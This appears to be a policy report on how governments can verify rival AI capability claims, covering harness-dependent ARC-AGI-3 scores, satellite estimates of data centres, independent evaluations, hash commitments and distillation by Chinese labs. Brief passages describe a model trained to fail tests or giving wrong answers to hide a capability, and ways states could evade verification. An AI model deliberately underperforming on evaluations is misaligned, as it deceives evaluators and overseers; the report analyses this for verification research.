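ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched the model. It reports two sets of scores for the same model on the same games, each with a different harness.

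| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model retains only what it writes in its notes between moves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve their hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Memory made far more difference than reasoning effort. Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

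Both scores are genuine, but news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own launch coverage made this comparison. The mistake is similar to using the Nevada formula for a Soviet test. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

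A harness can also hide a model's ability, so the higher score is not necessarily inflated. OpenAI had complained in July that the Standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest moves once the history grew too long. Changing those two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but Barnett and Thiergart give another example. In an early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

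A rival government worried about what OpenAI could do with Astra should pay more attention to the 99.9%, because OpenAI would presumably use its own best software. The 62.7% is the better score for judging how far ahead OpenAI is, but even that may exaggerate the lead, since TNW reports that a harness built by the chip company Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. None of the scores settles whether Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra has AGI.

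Developers can use a favourable harness and also select which results to report. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for Astra described its scores as "the maximum at any effort". A draft that OpenAI had sent to journalists gave 98.6% for ARC-AGI-3, and the published page gave 99.99%. These match, or nearly match, ARC Prize's results at max and high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the effort level with the higher score. The difference here is only about 1.4 percentage points, but with the Standard harness, the choice of effort level could add 45.

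### Does exaggeration cost too much?

AI companies have customers, investors and reputations to lose, which ought to discourage them from exaggerating. This is the kind of cost that Spence's model requires, since an honest company has nothing to fear when customers try its product. A company profits from exaggeration only if

$$G > qL$$

where *G* is what it gains, *q* is the probability that someone exposes it and *L* is what it loses if they do. Suppose that exaggerating is worth 3 to a company and exposure would cost it 10. If it expects exposure with probability 0.9, it stands to lose 9 on average and should stay honest. If the probability is 0.2, it stands to lose only 2, and exaggeration pays.

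A misleading demonstration is likely to be exposed when both the product and the test are public. Bloom could refute the Erdős claim because the solutions were in published papers, and users could look up the real Maverick's ranking within days of its release. Forlini used archived copies of OpenAI's launch page to show that some figures had changed after publication. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a set of very hard mathematics problems went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. OpenAI said it was correcting the figures to give its best estimates, and some of the changes favoured Anthropic. An engineer at Snorkel AI, which works on evaluations, told Forlini that such late changes were not unusual. But the hallucination test was OpenAI's own, and two Stanford researchers pointed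 out that the company had not disclosed even the number of questions in it. Outsiders could see that the figure had changed but could not work out which value was right.

It is less clear how much a company loses when someone catches it. After the Erdős episode, Demis Hassabis, the head of rival Google DeepMind, wrote "This is embarrassing", but Nusca does not report that OpenAI lost any business. Meta denied in 2025 that it had inflated Llama 4's results, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" them. By the time such an admission comes out, the company has already benefited from the publicity, and buyers may have moved on to newer models.

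The argument is weaker for unreleased models, because customers cannot try them. When OpenAI showed its o3 model in December 2024, before release, it reported a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems on which other models had scored less than 2%. The mathematicians who had contributed problems learned only afterwards that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark (Fortune, 2025). The funding does not show that the score was wrong, but it was a reason for doubt that outsiders had not known about, and they could not run the model themselves.

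Some developers let independent testers examine models before release, but this is voluntary. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side", Lawrence Chan, a former evaluator, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The prospect of a later release should somewhat discourage a company from exaggerating in a demonstration. But the version it sells may run on cheaper settings for good reasons, so the company has an innocent explanation if the product falls short of the demonstration.

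The argument is weaker still for governments. A defence ministry does not sell its best systems to the rivals it hopes to impress, so they cannot learn from using its drone swarm that it works only one time in fifty. Spies or leaks might expose the exaggeration, or a rival might test the claim in a crisis, but the crisis may never come. The Soviet government backdated its first bomb to 1947, and most outsiders could not tell. Exaggerating can frighten rivals into arming, but revealing real strength carries much the same risk, so rivals cannot treat a government's willingness to take that risk as a sign of honesty. A good record helps a government only if its rivals have been able to check its earlier claims.

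## What evidence of an AI capability can a rival check for itself?

A government that distrusts a rival's announcements can look at what the rival has built. Frontier AI takes warehouses full of specialised chips, which use as much power as a small city. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and chip purchases leave records. An analyst can use this evidence to estimate how much computing power a country or company has, but usually needs some help from the developer to find out what its models can do.

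### Reading a data centre from orbit

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways to look for secret AI projects without the other side's consent. Because the methods are meant for treaties, the paper also covers how a state might cheat.

| Method | What it can show | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Construction, cooling equipment, heat | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
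| Energy monitoring | Power use, and so a rough figure for computing | Mask the consumption, or put the site inside a power plant |
| Customs records | Unusual imports of chips | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Large purchases of hardware | Buy through shell companies |
| Insiders | Undeclared sites and projects | Keep the organisation small and secretive |

Epoch AI uses the first method routinely. Its *Methodology* says that cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says the cooling is the hardest to hide, because billions of dollars' worth of chips would overheat without it.

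It also gives a way to estimate power. Analysts count the cooling units, estimate the capacity of each from the number and size of its fans, and calculate the site's IT power, meaning the electricity that its computing equipment can draw:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and their model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit document converts to about 212 megawatts.

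The next step is from power to chips:

$$\text{number of chips} = \frac{\text{IT power}}{\text{power per chip} \times \text{overheads}}$$

These overheads cover the rest of the servers and the network. If the analysts do not know which chips a site holds, they infer it from what the owner was acquiring about three months earlier. Epoch AI's *Methodology* on chip ownership describes how they work out who buys Nvidia's chips. They start from Nvidia's disclosure that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, then divide that half among the companies using analysts' estimates and capital spending figures. Finally, they convert the chips at each site into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

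Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies these methods to a campus in Inner Mongolia. In March 2026, one building had cooling towers with no water vapour above them and a crane still over its roof, so Epoch AI judged that it was not yet running at full capacity. By May, coloured smears in the images showed that its fans were turning, and cars were parked outside. By August, three buildings were operating, with an estimated 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

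Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI estimated the capacity of four buildings at 286 megawatts from their cooling, then checked this against the substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts). The three figures roughly agree, but they don't measure how full the buildings are. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, based on reports about the surrounding district, and satellite images can't confirm that rate.

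Epoch AI's errors are modest for this kind of work. Where it had another figure to compare, its cooling model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure, and it thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. It has also made larger mistakes. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious fans outside. It was fitted to older equipment, so it may also misjudge new designs, such as the Chinese campus without central chiller plants described in Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*.

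Analysts must also find the sites. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%). Even when Epoch knows about a site, it often cannot tell which company is renting the chips.

National totals are even less certain. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria tried to count every chip that China has bought, smuggled, made or rented abroad, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. He is confident in that figure only to within a factor of ten. In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated the total from the work that Chinese AI systems do and got almost the same number. He calculated that this work needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then guessed that a fifth of China's chips are busy at any moment. His range for that fraction is 10% to 30%, which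 would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. Corvino acknowledges that the two estimates may agree partly by luck.

### Effective computing power

A rival that knew exactly how many chips a developer had still wouldn't know how well the developer uses them. Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing, an improvement called algorithmic progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, defines effective compute as physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. The paper applies this definition to chips that run AI models to do research, but it also works for training.

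For training, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast efficiency improves. They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, *C*. They then assumed that

$$C = k \log F + b$$

where *F* is the amount of computing used in training, *k* is how much capability extra computing buys, and *b* stands for the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they needed models that differed in size but shared the same training recipe, and they had enough data on only three such families, all from Meta. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

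$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

This figure is very uncertain, mainly because of *k*. If extra computing adds little capability, better methods must account for more of the observed progress. One of Meta's model families implied a fourfold improvement each year and another implied a twentyfold improvement. With statistical error included, the range is from 1-fold to 50-fold.

Two identical data centres, each with 80,000 H100-equivalents, could differ widely in effective computing power if one owner's methods were a year ahead of the other's. At the central estimate, the more advanced owner would have as much effective computing power as a site with 480,000 chips using the older methods. The range runs from no advantage to the equivalent of 4 million chips. Both sites would have the same fans, generators and substations. Satellite analysts can usually measure the hardware to within a factor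 of 1.4, but the gain from better methods is far more uncertain than that.

Other estimates of the yearly improvement are mostly lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six times. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) questions any single number, because the gains depend on how much computing a developer uses. An earlier estimate put the gain at 22,000-fold over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year, but according to the paper, very small training runs gained perhaps only 20-fold over the same period. Frontier developers do the largest training runs, where the gains are greatest, so the hidden factor is probably not trivial for the sites that worry governments.

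A rival can still learn something from the size of a data centre. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. To make up that fourteenfold difference through better methods, a developer at Horinger would have to be about a year and a half ahead if efficiency improves sixfold a year, and almost four years ahead if it only doubles. Leads that long would be surprising among companies that read the same research and hire from the same pool of people. Very large gaps in hardware are therefore decent evidence about who can train the biggest models, whereas better methods could easily close or reverse a twofold or threefold gap.

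Even effective computing power is an input to capability, and a developer can waste it on a failed training run or use it to answer customers' questions. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point cites the shock at the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap, efficient models as a sign of how hard it is to judge a rival's progress.

American aircraft caught debris from the first Soviet bomb on paper filters. The essay also argues that there will probably be no equivalent for the first superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, and that people will probably recognise such a system only gradually. This is a problem for proposals to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, because whoever makes the threat would have to know when a project was getting close.

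The essay makes its claim only about superintelligence, but the same reasoning applies to any capability that a developer keeps to itself. The particles on the filters came from the explosion, but any kind of computing heats a data centre, and a failed training run gives off as much heat as a successful one. This contrast with nuclear tests no longer holds once the owner uses the capability against someone. A new hacking tool may leave traces in the networks it enters, though the victims may not be able to tell whether an AI was responsible.

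### Why silence proves little

If seismometers around the world record nothing, there has almost certainly been no large underground nuclear test. Suppose the stations would detect such a test 99% of the time. An observer who thought there was a 20% chance that a rival had just conducted one should lower that estimate to about 0.25% if the stations detect nothing.

AI developers can have a powerful model for some time without anyone outside knowing. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Companies use this period to test their models and to work with them. If an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has gained some capability, and a developer that had gained it would stay silent for the first month with probability 0.8, a month of silence should lower the observer's estimate only to about 17%. Silence from a military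 laboratory that never announces anything has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the estimate. Laws passed in California and New York require frontier developers to report on the risks of models they use internally, which may give domestic regulators information that foreign governments lack.

A poor test result is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knows what is in a test could train its model to do badly on it. A developer might do this to avoid regulation, and a state might do it to avoid alarming a rival. Nuclear states can also hide their strength, by not testing or by testing a smaller weapon than they could build. But a state cannot easily hide a 20-kiloton explosion, whereas a model can hide a capability during the test itself by giving wrong answers.

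### Independent evaluators

A developer can invite outsiders to test its models if it wants people to believe its claims. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses the terms. Any company could withdraw without the public learning of it before it approved confidential information for publication. The companies could also remove confidential details, and METR disclosed a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. But the companies had no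 right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements.

Testers also have little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that evaluators and companies have reported. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 before its release and two weeks with a later OpenAI coding model, and the biosecurity group SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5. Testers are unlikely to find everything a model can do in that time.

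Such an evaluation is good evidence for people who trust the evaluator. A handful of outsiders see the model and some trade secrets, under agreements that limit what they can publish. A rival government has more reason to be suspicious, because officials in Beijing might wonder whether an American organisation that depends on the goodwill of American companies would be able to find the truth, or would tell it to them. METR also tried to avoid prominent comparisons between the companies' capabilities, though these would be especially useful to a rival. Still, evaluators looking for dangers have little motive to make a model look impressive, so a rival could reasonably give some weight to a finding that it is dangerously capable.

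### Hidden test questions

Two states could test each other's models directly if neither had to reveal its secrets. The developer wants to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since anyone who had them could run a copy. The tester wants to protect its questions, since a developer who saw them could train the model on them.

One solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that keeps its memory encrypted and runs only code that both sides have approved. It can also produce a signed record of which code and model it ran. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first live use of this approach on a proprietary Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model was tested on two sets of private questions, one from a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons and one from Singapore's AI safety institute on harmful content in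 the Singaporean context. The test did not require Google DeepMind to reveal its model or the evaluators to reveal their questions.

The result proves that a particular model earned a particular score on questions its developer had not seen. The method would prevent the leaked answers that undermined SWE-bench Verified, but it would not show that the questions were good or that the developer had supplied its best model. Hidden questions make it harder to train a model to fail specific items, but a developer could still train it to do badly on a whole subject, such as biology. The method is therefore better for proving that a model is strong than for proving that it is weak.

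*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers whether countries could use such a system on each other. Simple versions will probably be available soon, and checking that the code and weights match those the owner actually uses would show that the model was the right one. But existing AI chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, and the government that controls the building where the machine is kept could tamper with it in private. Both sides would also have to trust whoever designed the chip, which would be difficult for China if the chip were American.

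Test questions can be dangerous to share. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that tests of whether an AI can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons draw on information that governments want to protect. They still think research on verification may be well suited to cooperation between rivals, and they cite the Cold War Joint Verification Experiment as a precedent. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites and measured the yield of a nuclear explosion at each.

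### Live contests

In a public contest, somebody other than the developer sets the task, the problems are new and everyone sees the failures. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. The program ran on computers far from the board, so spectators could not see whether a person was choosing the moves. But very few people could have beaten Lee, and the next year AlphaGo won all three games against the top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

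A public Go match is about as close as an AI demonstration gets to an index, a signal that is hard to fake, because nobody without a capable program could have produced the results. A contest also reveals little about how a system works beyond its moves or answers. A rival state should accept the match as proof that the machine plays Go, but it is almost no help in judging whether the same developer could break into a power grid. States seldom want to hold public contests in the skills that matter most to their rivals.

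### Fingerprints of secret files

Some evidence would do harm if the developer published it. If a company's model finds a serious flaw in a widely used program, describing the flaw would convince doubters but also help criminals, so the company has to wait until someone has fixed it before publishing the details. In the meantime it can publish a hash commitment, a short string computed from the description that lets others confirm later that the description existed at the time and hasn't been changed.

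A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common choice, the string has 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string, or to recover a file from its string alone. The company joins its report *m* to a long random number *r* and publishes only the fingerprint:

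$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

Once the flaw is fixed, it releases *r* and *m*. Anyone can then put them through the same function and check that the result is *c*. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the secret file contained only the word "yes" or "no", a rival could hash both words and see which one matched.

A match proves that the company held that exact report when it published the fingerprint, but it doesn't show whether an AI wrote the report or how many failed attempts came before it. A company could also publish fingerprints of a hundred predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. It can address this suspicion by numbering the fingerprints when it publishes them and later revealing every prediction.

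Until the company discloses the material behind the fingerprint, the fingerprint looks the same as 64 random characters, so it reveals nothing and gives a rival no reason to believe the company. Afterwards, even a hostile state can check that the two match without trusting the company. The state only needs to know that the fingerprint appeared on the stated date, which is easy to confirm if many people kept copies.

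Hashes can also link different pieces of evidence. A developer could publish a hash of a model's weights on the day of a demonstration. If evaluators later test a model inside a sealed chip and find the same hash, they know its weights have not changed since the developer published it.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, identical except for colour, and want to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. Your friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them to you again. You then say whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and you would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576, so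 after 20 correct answers your friend is almost certain that the balls differ, but he still does not know which one is red.

A developer can use cryptography to prove how its model scored on a test. It first commits to the model by publishing a hash of the weights, and only then receives the questions, so it cannot have trained that model on them. It then runs the model and produces a mathematical proof that the committed weights gave answers earning a certain score. Others can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

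In principle, such a proof is the best evidence a suspicious state could ask for from a developer that will not release its model. The state would have to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, not an evaluator or a chip. It could still doubt whether the test measures anything important, but the larger obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes this as still prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of parameters, and treats such proofs as a medium- to long-term prospect.

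### A model that anyone can test

The simplest way for a developer to prove what a model can do is to let people use it. This is also the best objection to the idea that AI demonstrations are weaker signals than nuclear tests, because a foreign government can open an account, choose its own tasks, run each one as often as it likes and record every failure. The developer therefore cannot show it only the best of a hundred attempts.

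Repetition makes the evidence very strong. Suppose a rival wants to know whether a system succeeds 90% of the time or only half the time. It tries 20 fresh tasks of similar difficulty and the system completes 18. The likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^{18} \times \left(\frac{0.1}{0.5}\right)^{2} \approx 1{,}570$$

An observer who had given the higher figure only a 2% chance should now be about 97% sure of it. Twenty tasks might take an afternoon, and another government could repeat the exercise the next day.

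An AI developer's rivals are much better able to check what a released model can do than a nuclear state's rivals have ever been to check its weapons. They can test the model themselves, so they don't have to trust the developer. A nuclear explosion happens once, and other countries have only what their instruments recorded. They cannot ask the tester to repeat it in harder rock, or check whether the bomb would survive a flight on a missile. Analysts are still arguing about a faint tremor in China from 2020.

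What a rival can learn depends on its access to the model. If the developer hosts the model on its own computers, it can change the settings or replace the model without notice, and it may have trained the public version to refuse the tasks that most concern a defence ministry. The developer can also read the questions, so officials who submit their most worrying scenarios may reveal what they fear, unless they disguise who they are. These problems largely disappear with an open-weight model, which a rival can run in secret on its own machines, retrain to stop it refusing, and test with different harnesses. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, so the models outsiders can examine most thoroughly are usually slightly behind the best.

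Rivals also cannot reliably infer from a public model what its developer has kept back. If a company releases a model that can find software flaws, rivals can confirm that ability, but they cannot tell whether the company uses a better model internally. They cannot test military systems at all. To convince rivals of a military capability, a state could give them access to the system, but they could then use it themselves and perhaps train their own models on its answers.

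## Does a demonstration help rivals build the same thing?

Letting people use a model is the most convincing way to show what it can do, but it also gives them something to copy. Even a demonstration that outsiders can only watch may help a rival by proving that a goal is achievable or hinting at how it was achieved. Nuclear tests do both, because they prove that a bomb can be built and their fallout reveals part of its design. A model on public sale also lets rivals train their own models on its answers.

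### Knowing that it can be done

German physicists had concluded by 1942 that nobody was likely to build an atomic bomb in time to affect the war, and their project stayed small. In August 1945 the British were holding ten of them at Farm Hall, near Cambridge, and secretly recording their conversations. When news of Hiroshima arrived, Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, did not believe it at first. That evening he guessed that such a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. Eight days later he gave the others a lecture that got the physics roughly right and put the amount at a small fraction of a ton. Nobody had shown him a design, but he knew that the bomb had worked, so he went back and found his mistake.

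An example with invented numbers shows why this knowledge is valuable. Suppose a government can think of eight ways to build something. Each costs 1 to try, at most one works, and success is worth 10. If the government sees only a 20% chance that any of them works, trying them in turn would return 2 and cost 7.3 on average, so it should not start. Once a rival has shown that one of them works, but not which one, the programme would return 10 and cost 4.5 on average, because the government can expect to find the right approach about halfway down the list.

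Soviet scientists learned less from Hiroshima than Heisenberg did, because spies inside the American project had been reporting to Moscow for years. The bombing mattered more to Soviet leaders. Two weeks later, Stalin put the Soviet project under a special committee led by Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, and let the committee take whatever labour and materials it wanted.

The United States then helped rivals narrow down which approaches to try. On 12 August 1945 it released *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official account by the physicist Henry Smyth, usually called the Smyth Report. The report described which ways of separating uranium isotopes and making plutonium had worked, but left out how to build the bomb, including the use of explosives to squeeze the plutonium. The Soviet government thought the report useful enough to print about 30,000 copies of a translation.

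AlphaFold 2, an AI program from the company now called Google DeepMind, is a good modern comparison. It predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind entered it in CASP14, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. On 30 November 2020, the organisers announced that AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. A score of about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement.

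A group led by David Baker at the University of Washington had come second. By mid-June 2021, six and a half months after DeepMind's demonstration, it had posted a paper on its own program, RoseTTAFold, which approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy. DeepMind did not publish its full method until July. Baker's group said it had explored designs using ideas related to DeepMind's.

Baker's group had more to go on than the contest result, because DeepMind had also outlined its approach in a talk at the CASP14 conference. Anyone could download the protein structures needed for training, and the group had worked on the problem for decades. A laboratory without that experience would have learned from CASP14 that the problem could be solved, but would still have been years from solving it.

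### Hints about the method

The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) why secrets are hard to sell. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth without seeing it, but once he has seen it he has no need to pay. Patents partly solve this problem, because an inventor who holds one can reveal an idea and still charge for its use.

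An AI developer trying to convince a rival state of its capabilities has much the same problem as Arrow's seller of an idea, because the details it discloses as proof can be used by the other side. Patents can't stop a foreign defence ministry from using them, so the developer's best option is usually to show results and hide the method. This works better for AI than for most ideas Arrow had in mind, because a program can answer questions without revealing how it was made.

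OpenAI previewed its o1 model on 12 September 2024. Earlier models usually began answering at once, whereas o1 first wrote out a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI said that o1 averaged 74% on the AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school students, against 12% for its earlier GPT-4o. The company showed users only a summary of the reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the rest. But *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, its announcement of the model, gave rivals clues about how o1 was built. It said that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which means training by reward, and that scores kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think. It also included a few examples of the full reasoning.

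In the invented example, a hint that cut the list from eight approaches to two would reduce the expected cost from 4.5 to 1.5. But a wrong guess about the hint could waste money. Many outside researchers suspected that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, or that OpenAI had trained a second model to grade each step. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried both ideas and reported that it could not make either work well.

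What did work was simpler. DeepSeek took a model it had already trained, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and set it problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem, the model wrote a group of *G* solutions and the program gave each one a reward *r*, mainly for reaching the right answer. Each solution's score was its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

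If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct solution scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes solutions with positive scores more probable and the others less probable.

The paper *DeepSeek-R1*, which DeepSeek published on 20 January 2025, reports that this procedure raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek had given this version, R1-Zero, no worked examples of reasoning, but its solutions grew longer and it started to check and revise its own work. The solutions were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added thousands of worked examples and further training to make the finished model, R1. R1 scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December.

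That was 130 days after OpenAI's preview. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. DeepSeek had a head start because it had published the scoring method above in February 2024, seven months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. The preview probably helped most by showing that reinforcement learning for reasoning justified a large amount of computing, and by giving DeepSeek a score to aim for.

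Whether DeepSeek developed its models independently is disputed. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that DeepSeek had used American models' outputs to train R1 and V3. In the version of their paper that *Nature* published in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers had denied doing so deliberately. They conceded that V3's training data included web pages containing text by OpenAI's models, but noted that the data ended in July 2024, before o1 existed.

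The agencies may have evidence that they cannot publish. But the central finding does not depend only on DeepSeek's account. Within days of R1's release, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues used the same kind of training on a much smaller model. For about $30, and without another model to copy, the small model learned to check its own work on a number puzzle.

### Training on the answers

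Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. They collect a large set of questions, record the teacher's answers, discard any that fail a check, and adjust the student to make it more likely to write the remaining answers.

Language models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If *x* is the question and *y* is the teacher's answer, training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

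$$L = -\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *y*<sub>t</sub> is the token at position *t* and *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> is everything before it. Suppose the teacher's next token is "therefore" and the student gives it a probability of 0.05. That token adds about 3.0 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the token adds only 0.22. Repeating this over millions of tokens makes the student's answers more like the teacher's, including any intermediate steps they show.

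The student's developer never needs the teacher's weights. If the teacher's answers are random samples from its own probabilities, the average loss on a question is

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = H(p_{\text{teacher}}) + D_{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}})$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the teacher is, and the student cannot change it. The second measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero only when they match. With enough answers and a large enough student, reducing the loss would therefore make the student reproduce the teacher's behaviour on that question. In practice the answers are limited, and the student may still do badly on kinds of questions nobody asked the teacher.

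The R1 paper shows how much effort a follower can save by copying a stronger model rather than repeating the discovery process on its own. DeepSeek trained an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47% on AIME. Another copy of the same model, trained on R1's answers instead, scored 72.6%.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on a large scale, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China.

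| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic says it caught MiniMax learning from its models while MiniMax was still training a new model of its own. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If this is right, a rival was learning from Anthropic's new model before most customers had tried it.

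In a later report, Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories and gave much larger numbers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, more than 23 million to Moonshot over the same months, and more than 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation on 30 September 2026. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* adds that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot. Moonshot had previously denied developing its models through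 distillation. Anonymous sources have also claimed that Moonshot and DeepSeek relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs for their newest models, but neither company had confirmed this, and nobody has published server logs or training data that would settle it. Lichtenberg (2026) also describes a years-long debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

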